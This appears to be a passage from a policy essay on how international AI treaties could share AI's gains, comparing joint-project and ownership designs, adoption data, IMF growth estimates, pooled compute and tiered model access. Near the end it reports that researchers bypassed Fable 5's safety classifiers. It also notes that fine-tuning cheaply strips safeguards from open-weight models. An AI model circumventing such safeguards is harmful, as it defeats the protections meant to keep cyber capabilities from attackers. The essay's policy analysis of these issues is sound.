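That comparison shows that open investment spreads ownership more widely than nationalisation, but most of the improvement comes from including wealthier foreigners. A farmer in Malawi without savings would own nothing in either case. Bostrom suggests that charities, sovereign wealth funds or a fund controlled by the United Nations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, but somebody would have to donate the money. He also expects governments to tax the profits and spend some of the revenue on the public. By default, most of that tax would go to the country where the company is incorporated.

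Public ownership doesn't by itself benefit people in other countries. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's idea of a sovereign wealth fund, which would give only the American public a stake in AI. The US government already owns significant stakes in Intel and US Steel, as Prospect notes, and their returns don't go to people abroad. To share the returns more widely, a treaty would have to assign some of the shares to other countries or commit a company's owners in advance to a windfall clause.

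MAGIC could do more for Malawi than either shareholding model if members divided the gains by population, and much less if they divided them by contribution. Its scientific discoveries would help sooner, provided Malawi had the clinics and manufacturers to use them. Plan A would help countries with engineers and computing power to develop their own AI. Malawi has little of either, so it would mostly gain from lower prices if dozens of companies competed to sell similar models.

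### Why a leader would share its lead

MAGIC offers the United States little beyond protection from a catastrophe in return for abandoning the most valuable part of its AI industry. To accept, American leaders would have to believe that the danger was severe and that China wouldn't cheat. Plan A also depends on leaders believing that the danger is severe. The AI Futures Project thinks the race will probably end in human extinction or in a tiny group controlling the world's only superintelligences, and a government that shared this view would have good reason to give up its lead.

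But governments may not agree. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the hypothetical risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to a stronger international consortium that constrains their military and exposes their research. Inspections that show both sides are keeping a deal don't make its terms acceptable. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that Plan A would also require the United States to force very powerful companies to give up most of the value of their intellectual property, and to surrender much of its lead over China. The METR employee likes the idea but expects a more limited system of outside auditing.

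Forethought designed its project to appeal to the United States, which would keep a majority of the votes, share the cost with allies and get reliable access to chips. If recent trends continue, the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so sharing the cost is a serious incentive. The other founders could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, or allies could start a rival project. These threats are more credible than any Europe could make in 1964, when it considered a competing satellite system but realised that it lacked the technology.

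Some countries might develop advanced AI together without waiting for the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers" pool infrastructure and the expensive early stage of training, then specialise in areas where they needn't match the leaders' scale. They could sell reliable AI to industries that want control over their tools. The partnership would give its members more bargaining power, and possibly a product of their own. But unless it accepted the same limits as everyone else, it would add another competitor to the race.

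Open investment would require the leader to give up the least. The United States would keep the company, most of the tax revenue and the power to regulate, and Bostrom expects wealthy shareholders at home and abroad to defend the arrangement because they profit from it. He admits that open investment wouldn't currently persuade rivals to abandon their own projects. China could own 20% of an American company and still lose access to the company's best models through an export control. The designs easiest for a leader to accept tend to change least about who controls AI. Forethought's design is a partial exception, since it could put real constraints on the United States if the rule about founders survived the negotiations.

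### Whether one project would hold too much power

If MAGIC worked, whoever controlled its single laboratory would control the most powerful technology in the world. A faction of its staff or its host state might take it over. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, but Singapore couldn't defend the laboratory against a great power. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, which would be harder to seize but also harder to secure.

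Forethought considers a joint project worse than well-regulated private companies on concentration of power, but better than a project run by the United States alone. Each member would have reason to demand safeguards because it fears the others. The founders would all have kill switches for the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to use a model. These safeguards would protect the founders better than a promise, but only by letting them stop the project. If the United States seized the data centres, the other founders could shut them down, but they would not receive the profits they had invested for.

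Bostrom thinks a private company offers a different protection, because the company and the government can resist each other. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb under such secrecy that Vice President Truman didn't know about it until he became president. The protection from private ownership would be weaker in the version of his model with a single AGI company, because the government could help that company by restricting its competitors and waiving antitrust rules. The two might then have more reason to cooperate than to check each other.

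Plan A avoids a monopoly by keeping many developers at a similar level of capability. No company could gain a secret lead if it had to publish its research, and a company that tried to take power would face dozens of others with comparable systems. The danger is that a developer breaks the rules, which is the problem MAGIC's monopoly was meant to solve.

### Whether wide participation would leak dangerous knowledge

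A laboratory with staff from nearly 200 countries would be easy to spy on, and some of the staff might have diplomatic protection. Bostrom thinks the risk of spying is a serious weakness of a joint project modelled on CERN, where leaks of physics research do no harm.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that including more countries may make MAGIC less secure. They propose broad membership of the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research, with background checks, isolated computers and scientists who know only their own part of the work. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, to show that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example because Soviet agents inside it passed its secrets to Moscow. Even safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For instance, a method that made small models as capable as large ones might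 make the largest models far more powerful.

Shared ownership exposes much less of the technology than joint development does. A country can receive dividends without seeing the weights or the training methods, just as Intelsat's users could make telephone calls without knowing how to build a rocket. Forethought uses this distinction to propose full technological access for a few founders and limited access for everyone else. The other countries would get money and services with little risk of leaks. But they would learn nothing that could help them build AI themselves, and they would have to trust the founders about what the project was making.

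Plan A accepts that the knowledge will spread and relies on controlling the computing power needed to use it. Miotti worries that some projects could be too small to find. Publishing research would make this worry more urgent, because every country and company would immediately have any new training method that needs much less computing power.

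## Whether the gains would concentrate without a treaty

Plans to share AI's benefits usually start from a prediction that the gains would otherwise go to a few companies and countries. The first problem Dennis and colleagues list is that this prediction may be wrong. If most people end up using AI anyway, or get richer because it speeds up economic growth everywhere, benefit sharing would be redundant.

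Some of the disagreement comes from whether people measure AI use, productivity or profits. If an accountant in Malawi starts using an American chatbot, she immediately counts as a user, but Malawi produces more only if she gets more work done. The profit on her subscription goes to shareholders who probably live elsewhere. So AI use could spread widely while productivity rose mostly in rich countries and profits went to a few owners.

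### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st at 31.3%, so a country can lead in building AI without leading in its use.

AI use was estimated at 27.5% in the Global North, which is mostly rich countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft emphasises that this gap is widening, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 points. But the ratio has hardly changed, with Northerners 1.75 times as likely to use AI in early 2025 and 1.79 times as likely a few quarters later. When a technology is spreading quickly everywhere, the gap in points can widen for years and then close as the leaders run out of new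 users. Microsoft's averages also imply that roughly seven in ten users already live in the Global South, because its population is so much larger.

Microsoft bases these figures on data that its own software collects, which THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) describes as coming from over a billion Windows devices. It then adjusts for other kinds of device, internet access and population. Someone in Malawi who uses a chatbot only on an Android phone is counted only through these adjustments, and such users are common in poorer countries.

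Internet access explains a large part of the gap. Microsoft puts it at 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing use by access suggests that about 31% of northerners who are online use AI, and 23% of southerners. If southerners online used AI at the northern rate, the South's figure would rise from 15.4% to about 20%, which leaves more than half of the gap in place. (This is rough, since Microsoft builds internet access into its estimates.)

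Language also affects adoption. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Developers can fix this when they have a reason to. Newer models handle Japanese much better, and use in Japan grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Use in Laos grew by 31% in the same period, from a much lower base. No African country was among the 15 where use grew fastest.

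The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) shows a much steeper divide. In April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The World Bank counted only ChatGPT, a year before Microsoft's data, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, the largest upper-middle-income country. These differences may partly explain why the World Bank's figures diverge from Microsoft's, but they probably don't explain the 0.7%.

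Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per person used its model, Claude, 0.7% more relative to their working-age population. At that rate, a country ten times as rich uses Claude about five times as much per person, so usage is spread less unequally than income. In 2025 Singapore used Claude at 4.6 times the rate expected for its population, India at 0.27 times and Nigeria at 0.2 times.

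Using Anthropic's own data, Strauss (2026) finds in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* that GDP per person does not explain adoption well among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If he is right, middle-income governments may be able to do a lot to increase adoption before their countries become rich.

Claude usage is converging within the United States but not between countries. Anthropic (2026) estimated in January that, if the trend continued, American states would reach equal usage per person in two to five years. By March the share of the ten states that use Claude most had fallen from 40% to 38%, while the top 20 countries' share of per-person usage had risen from 45% to 48%. Americans in every state can get the same product at the same price on similar connections. Convergence among the states is a reason to expect AI to spread through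 markets once those conditions hold, but it doesn't show that they will hold in countries like Malawi.

### Where the computers are

The World Bank's figures for data centres are more unequal than any of the figures for use. High-income countries had 77% of the world's colocation capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Colocation centres rent space to many customers, so these figures leave out the sites that companies such as Google build for themselves. The World Bank took the data from the research company TeleGeography and calls its findings on computing power "just indicative", because companies and governments keep so much secret.

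High-income countries produce 64% of the world's output, so their share of data centres is somewhat larger than their share of output. Low-income countries have about 9% of the world's people, 0.3% of its output and almost none of its data centres. Poverty explains most of their lack of data centres, but not all of it.

A country can use AI without having its own data centre. The World Bank notes that computing power is traded across borders and that cloud services can partly replace domestic facilities. But hardly any of that trade reaches the poorest countries. The United States supplied 87% of the world's cloud computing exports in 2023, of which 84% went to high-income countries, 16% to middle-income countries and close to nothing to low-income ones. An imported service can also stop, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

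AI development is also concentrated. High-income countries account for 87% of notable AI models and 91% of the venture capital invested in AI start-ups. China, with 13% of models, is the only large exception. The World Bank nevertheless thinks that most developing countries don't need to build the underlying models and can adapt open ones to local needs.

### What the economic models predict

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated how much AI would raise output in different parts of the world over ten years. They began with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Each region's productivity gain depends on three things:

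- Exposure is the share of workers in jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do.
- Preparedness is an index from 0 to 1 that covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
- Access is whether the region can get AI technology at all. It equals 1 if nothing restricts it.

The paper multiplies exposure, preparedness and access to AI together and scales the result against a benchmark country. In services that aren't traded abroad, such as schools and hospitals, the United States scores 0.67 on exposure and 0.77 on preparedness, while low-income countries score 0.47 and 0.35. The products are 0.52 and 0.16, so schools and hospitals in low-income countries would get about a third of the American productivity gain, even with the same access to AI.

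Cerutti and colleagues then fed these gains into a model of the world economy with trade and investment. The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years with AI than without it. The high and low cases reflect disagreement about how useful AI will be.

| Region | Preparedness | Extra output, high case | Extra output, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
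| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains, but the richest gain most. A 2.7% gain is worth $27 per person a year in a country that produces $1,000 per person, while a 5.4% gain is worth about $4,600 in the United States, which produces around $85,000 per person.

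All of these results assume unrestricted access to AI. Halving access for low-income and emerging economies other than China cuts their gains by about one percentage point and leaves the American gain more than three times that of low-income countries. A treaty that guaranteed access to models would therefore prevent that loss but do little about the inequality that exists even with full access. Raising each country's preparedness to that of the best-prepared country in its group helps but doesn't close the gap either.

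Other studies reach similar conclusions. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper covering 56 economies and 16 industries, finds that advanced economies are likely to benefit more in the short run. An OECD paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), argues that poorer countries risk gaining less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. These papers are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the Bank for International Settlements paper combines exposure with readiness much as the IMF does, and the OECD paper also relies on poorer countries' mix of industries. All of these studies could be wrong if AI turned out to help farmers and nurses more than office workers.

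The size of the effect is even less certain. Cerutti and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years and another with a median of 6.8%. Their high case, 4.3%, is still far smaller than the gains many treaty advocates expect from AI that could do most human work. The IMF model leaves out unemployment and wage inequality. It also leaves out foreign ownership, so it can't show who would receive the profits.

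### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

In the IMF model, a country with few exposed jobs gains little but loses nothing. Other economists think poorer countries could end up worse off than if AI had never been invented. A 2021 paper by Anton Korinek, Martin Schindler and Joseph Stiglitz, cited by Dennis and colleagues, suggests that AI might widen the economic gap between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that labour-saving technology will erode the trade advantage that low wages give many poor countries. Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alonso and others in which advances in robotics could reduce output in developing countries, especially when robots replace unskilled workers.

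A made-up example shows how this could happen. An American bank pays $8 million a year for a call centre in the Philippines. An AI company offers to answer the calls for $2 million. The bank accepts, and the Filipino workers find other jobs that pay half as much.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the Philippines | $8 million | $4 million |
| Saving for the bank | none | $6 million |
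| Revenue of the AI company | none | $2 million |
| Total | $8 million | $12 million |

The world is better off, even after the AI company pays for its chips and electricity, but the Philippines has lost $4 million. Giving Filipino companies free access to the same AI wouldn't make up the loss. They could offer to answer the calls with it, but so could anyone else, and their low wages would no longer give them an advantage. A cash payment would make up the loss, and the bank and the AI company could fund it because together they gained $8 million, twice what the Philippines lost.

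The example leaves out the Philippines' gains from using AI at home, such as cheaper software or better medical advice. Those gains could exceed the loss in a large economy that sells little abroad, but they are less likely to do so in a small economy that depends on a single labour-intensive export.

The evidence from 2025 doesn't show this happening on a large scale. According to the World Bank, call-centre staff, teachers and nurses in several developing countries were more often using AI as a coach or co-worker than being replaced by it. Between 2021 and 2024, vacancies that required AI skills grew by 16% in upper-middle-income countries and 11% in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 2% in high-income countries, though often from a very low base. But the World Bank also warns of "premature de-professionalization", in which countries lose the chance to create well-paid skilled jobs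 before they have many of them. The 2025 evidence is also a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do whole jobs unaided.

### Falling prices and free models

The strongest argument that the gains would spread without a treaty is that AI is getting cheaper. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that sending a million tokens (fragments of words) to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and receiving a million back each month would cost $18, about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. They added that prices were falling rapidly. If the price of the same capability fell by 90%, those shares would drop to 0.9% and 1.7%, and an Ethiopian clinic would then find it harder to pay for electricity than for AI.

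However, the cost of using AI also depends on how many tokens a task takes. A system that works through a long task by itself may use ten times as many tokens as a chatbot answering a question, which would cancel a tenfold fall in the price per token. Poorer users might then be able to afford last year's uses of AI but not the most valuable new ones.

Open-weight models limit what companies can charge. By common estimates, the best of them trail the best closed models by only a few months. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times. Cerutti and colleagues take some hope from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly trained a strong model with less computing power than its rivals. They compare it with M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that let people who had never had a bank account send money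 by phone.

Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the use. A rural clinic loses little by using a model that was the best in the world six months ago. A software company in Nairobi could lose a contract to a rival in California with a newer model, and the lag could be decisive for a government worried about cyberattacks. Even when a model's weights are free, a clinic still has to rent or buy the computing power to run it, and it will get new models only as long as some well-funded developer chooses to publish them.

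ChatGPT reportedly has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world, and few technologies have reached so many people so quickly. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries accounted for over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam among the heaviest users. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. A benefit-sharing scheme might well be redundant in India, at least for basic access, but it would not be in a low-income country such as Malawi.

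### Wide use without wide gains

The number of users is a poor measure of what they gain. Microsoft's measure includes anyone who used a generative AI product in the period, so a student who asked one question counts as much as a programmer who works with AI all day. Anthropic has found that as Claude spreads, people ask it more personal questions about sport, product comparisons and home maintenance. People may value the answers, but these uses won't do much for a country's output.

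Gains in output come mostly from organisations that change how they work. The World Bank puts deliberate adoption by companies at only 8% even in advanced economies, and lower in developing ones. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports that people in richer countries mainly use Claude to help with their work, while those in lower-income countries more often hand over whole tasks. It isn't clear which raises incomes more. Anthropic warned that the benefits may concentrate in regions that are already rich if productivity gains are larger in countries that use AI more.

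Even when AI makes workers more productive, the gain may go to someone else. If the Malawian accountant can do twice as many accounts and so can all her competitors, her fees will probably fall. Her clients benefit, and if they are Malawian shops, the gain stays in Malawi. If a translator's fees fall in the same way and her clients are foreign publishers, the gain goes abroad.

Profits depend mainly on competition. If several companies sell similar models, prices will approach the cost of running them, and most of the value will go to users. If one or two companies control something that everyone needs, they can keep much more of the value. By the World Bank's figures, competition is weaker in the chips and cloud computing that models depend on. Nvidia had 92% of the market for data centre graphics chips in 2023, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the cloud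 market. A price war between chatbot companies would help users everywhere without necessarily reducing chip suppliers' profits.

Shareholders receive those profits, and Bostrom estimates that worldwide inequality in stock ownership is close to the maximum. The prediction of concentration is therefore safest for ownership. It is less clear how much this matters, because the profits may be small compared with the value that users get for free. Concentrated ownership matters most if AI replaces a large share of the world's workers. Wages would then shrink as a source of income, and people who owned nothing could struggle to pay for food and land even if services were cheap.

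### How a cap could create the concentration

Most of this evidence comes from a world in which anyone with enough money and chips can train a model. A treaty that capped training would change that. Dennis and colleagues warn that safety restrictions can consolidate power among a few actors, intentionally or not, and cite the lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

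A cap on training could concentrate the gains by keeping out new competitors. Suppose two companies charge $10 for an hour of AI work that costs them $2 to provide. Without a treaty, a newcomer might train an equally good model and charge $4. If customers in poorer countries bought 10 billion hours a year, they would save $60 billion a year. If a treaty lets the two companies keep selling the models they have already trained but forbids the newcomer to train one as large, that $60 billion stays with the two companies' shareholders.

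Safety rules can have a similar effect without forbidding anything. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. Governments might have good reasons to ban publishing the weights of powerful models, but a ban would also remove the free alternative that keeps prices down.

A ceiling that also applied to the leaders' existing models would have less of this effect. Better algorithms would let companies get more out of the permitted computing power, but they would help newcomers less the more a treaty restricted research on them. A joint laboratory with a monopoly, such as MAGIC, would face no competition, so its members would set its prices.

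A cap might also protect poorer countries for a while. If it stopped companies from building AI that could run a call centre unaided, Filipino call-centre workers would keep their jobs, and their government would have more time to prepare. The total gains from AI would be smaller, but fewer of them would come at those workers' expense.

So benefit sharing may be necessary only if there is a treaty. ChatGPT's rapid spread doesn't settle whether it would be needed under a treaty, because ChatGPT spread under rules that the treaty would replace. Negotiators could write the treaty to preserve competition, for example with an access clause requiring companies with models above the cap to license them to rival sellers.

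### What would show that sharing is redundant

Figures on AI use would be the easiest evidence to check. They would support the view that a treaty is redundant for spreading the gains if people in poor countries who have internet access came to use AI as much as people in rich countries do, at prices they could afford and for similar kinds of work. Microsoft finds that the gap widens sharply among countries with GDP per person below $20,000, so the figures for the poorest of them matter most. Use could rise in India while stagnating in Malawi, and a global average would not show the difference.

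Productivity is much harder to judge from national statistics. In the IMF's high case, the American gain exceeds that of low-income countries by about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. A drought or a change in copper prices could easily outweigh a difference that small. More direct evidence would come from trials that compare clinics, schools and companies with and without AI in poor countries, and from the earnings of industries that AI might displace. If the Philippines' income from call centres and similar services held up, or if its workers moved to jobs that paid as well, the fear about cheap labour would look exaggerated.

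Prices that stay close to costs at every layer of the AI supply chain, including chips, would suggest that profits are not concentrating. Prices well above costs would suggest that owners are keeping the gains, in which case markets would not be spreading them to poorer countries unless people there held a substantial part of the shares.

All of this would have to hold after a treaty's limits took effect. Suppose that three years into a cap, a hospital in Malawi could buy the same permitted models as a hospital in Boston from several suppliers, the price had kept falling, and the Malawian hospital's patients were recovering faster than before. There would then be little need for a fund to provide AI access. If the price had instead stopped falling when the cap began, the treaty would have created that need.

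## How compute, model access and money could be shared

A treaty could promise Malawi a share of AI's gains in the form of chips, a subscription to a foreign company's model, or money. The chips are useless without reliable electricity and engineers. A subscription requires much less of both, but the supplier can cancel it quickly. Malawi could spend the money on chips, a subscription or other needs, such as mosquito nets.

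### Chips, cloud credits and pooled data centres

A country with its own chips can train a model, adapt an existing one, or run finished applications. A small national centre is relatively affordable. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give. With cooling and networking, they would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts continuously, about as much as 1,000 American homes. The building, power supply and staff would cost extra.

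Poor internet access would limit who benefited. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. They cite a study that found 47% of the region's city dwellers had internet access, compared with 12% of its rural residents. A data centre in Lilongwe could serve the city's main hospital while most village clinics still couldn't connect to it.

Skilled staff are hard to keep. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, and leading companies pay their top researchers more than $1 million a year. If a donor paid for training but nobody created local jobs, the engineers could end up working in California.

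Chips are hard to take back once delivered, and even a small centre with a thousand H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 operations that both Miotti's draft treaty and the MIRI draft set on training. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, the centre would perform about 3.5 × 10^22 operations a day and reach the limit in 29 days. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. Manufacturers might one day build usage controls into the chips, but Dennis and colleagues say this needs substantial research.

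Cloud credits avoid most of these problems. The donor pays a cloud company, and the recipient's developers use chips in a data centre elsewhere. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, renting 20 for a start-up for a week would cost the donor $8,400. Renting a thousand all year would cost about $22 million, so a donor with that much demand to meet might do better to buy the chips. Governments, charities or cloud companies could pay. The United States, Britain and the European Union already fund computing for researchers, but most such schemes are in rich countries and may widen the gap with poorer ones.

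The provider can check whether a customer's work looks like a large training run, and it can close the account. A donor worried about misuse will like both features, but a health ministry may not. A foreign company would be processing its patients' records, and the ministry would have to find money or another supplier when the credits ran out. Rich countries have similar worries. In *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, Sherman (2026) argues that Britain needs computing power under its own control as well as partnerships with AI companies.

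Several countries could instead pay for one data centre and share its time, much as European states share the machines at CERN. Suppose ten countries pool a thousand chips. If each gets a fixed hundred, none can do anything large, but if they take turns, each has all thousand for about 36 days a year, long enough for one training run at the 10^24 limit. Pooling gives small countries capabilities that none could afford alone, including some that a treaty may prohibit, though it also gives inspectors one site to visit instead of ten.

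Several groups have proposed pools of this kind. A workshop at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, IGF's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), set out to design a prototype "Global Alliance for Computational Power" using lessons from the vaccine alliance Gavi. Devdiscourse's *India AI Summit Launches Report to Democratise Compute for Global South* describes a roadmap from the New Delhi summit for using public and philanthropic money to help start shared regional centres, though one speaker warned that a shortage of skilled people could limit their use. Xi Jinping has proposed that the BRICS+ countries, which include China, India and Brazil, pool compute, share foundation models and train people together, according to Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal*.

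A foreign cloud company can't cut off a pool's members by closing their account. Members can still lose access if the host government seizes the building, or gradually if the United States refuses to sell them new chips. They also need a fair way to allocate time. Duke Deep Tech, in its write-up of an event supported by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that shared compute could protect countries' agency only if its governance is transparent, legitimate and aligned with public interests. If China supplied most of a BRICS+ pool, for example, smaller members would want rules to stop China favouring its friends.

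The G20, which brings together the largest economies, is one possible organiser. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* on 24 September 2026. An earlier policy brief, *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2025), proposes that the G20 bring together development banks, cloud companies, universities and civil society to build AI capacity in poorer countries. It also recommends that the G20 agree on how to value contributions of computing power, data and experts' time, which would prevent arguments. For example, a cloud company might give credits with a list price of $10 million for machines that cost it $3 million to run. Either figure is defensible, but the choice determines whether the company is credited with more or less than a country that gave $5 million in cash.

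The G20 seems unlikely to create a strong institution soon. In September 2026 its members endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, a US proposal that urges governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles don't rule out a shared data centre, since it isn't a regulator, but someone would have to check what its users were training, which is a lot like regulation.

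### Cheaper use of ordinary models

Access to a finished model requires much less of the recipient, who needs a device, an internet connection and enough knowledge to notice when an answer is wrong. Price can still be an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

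An AI company could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, and might profit from it, because each extra user costs little and a Malawian who won't pay $20 might pay $2. One problem is that a customer in Boston could pretend to be in Malawi by routing their connection through it. Checking payment cards or phone numbers would stop some of this but would also exclude some Malawians. A bigger problem is that companies may already be selling below cost to win users, which would leave little room for a further discount.

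Governments can subsidise access too. Gavi's donors already pay for vaccines in lower-income countries, and donors could similarly pay for clinics to use an API. Leading states can also lend foreign buyers the money, though borrowers have to repay it. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million of finance for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, which is a tiny amount.

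Donors could also create a market for tools that nobody sells yet. Under an advance market commitment, they promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody makes one that works, and they pay nothing if every attempt fails. For example, they might offer $5 for each consultation, up to ten million consultations, with a system that helps nurses diagnose malaria in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. Because such a tool does only one thing, it carries less risk of misuse than a general model.

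API access is easy to supervise, because the developer sees the requests and can refuse them, but it is just as easy to withdraw.

### Restricted models and who gets them

Developers also decide who may use their most dangerous models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, which would help a hospital repair its systems but would also help a gang break into them. Anthropic selects the model's users because the hospital and the gang might send the same request, and a filter that checks only the request can't always distinguish them.

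Anthropic released a preview of Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. The launch partners were American organisations such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. As with the cloud company above, the credits may cost the giver less than their face value. According to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), about 50 initial partners had made more than 10,000 findings by early June.

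In June, Anthropic released the next version in two forms, built on the same underlying model. Only trusted partners could use Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block anything that looks like a harmful cybersecurity task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

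The safeguards didn't satisfy the US government. Its order of 12 June, which cut off foreign users, followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company ran that test itself and wanted to play down the finding. If Anthropic is right, the order took Fable 5 away from European hospitals while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

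Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. A treaty that guaranteed access would have to deal with such errors, because a Kenyan bank's security team would not really have access to a model that refused half its requests.

The episode also showed why tiered access depends on identity checks. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Checking who logs in isn't enough, because many companies build models into software that sends requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig warns that an export control can reach foreign employees who use a model indirectly through such software. An access clause would need to say who must prove what, and a small clinic might struggle with requirements that a bank could meet easily.

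Foreign partners waited longest for Mythos 5. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over partners abroad. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the model only in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, and a person familiar with the matter said that Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, didn't either.

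India had no members in Project Glasswing at first. Its software industry association reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide, and in June the company extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November organisations had to pass a verification programme, which assigned each one to a tier that determined the security work it could do. Malawi's government has the same need to protect its hospitals, but it lacks the large software industry that allowed India to make its case.

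OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, starting with selected customers. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For both models, an American company decided who got access, sometimes under pressure from its government.

A treaty could replace this discretion with a rule. For instance, each member's national cybersecurity agency might receive the defensive version of any new model within 60 days of its release, provided the agency passed a security audit. The agency could then scan hospitals, banks and power companies for flaws. Other countries would benefit too, since attacks spread across borders. But an agency with ten engineers might find 5,000 flaws and have time to repair only 200, leaving it with a list of 4,800 flaws that could be used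 to attack its own country. The treaty would therefore also have to provide people to help with repairs.

### Open weights

The Hindustan Times compares using a closed model to renting, and using an open-weight model to owning with higher infrastructure costs. The developer of an open-weight model pays for training and publishes the weights, while the recipient pays for the computing power to run the model and for engineers to adapt it. Adapting a model to a language with little written material also takes data. The Canadian AI company Cohere has collected text in dozens of underrepresented languages through its Aya project.

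Nobody can recall published weights, so a ministry that had downloaded a model could have kept using it throughout the June suspension, even if the developer had gone bankrupt or the two governments had stopped speaking. Publishing weights gives the recipient more independence than any other way of sharing access.

The danger is just as permanent, because a developer that discovers a serious problem after release can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that a user can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), at minimal cost and effort. Well-meaning users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, and standard tests often miss this. Licences don't help much. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly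 used its models anyway.

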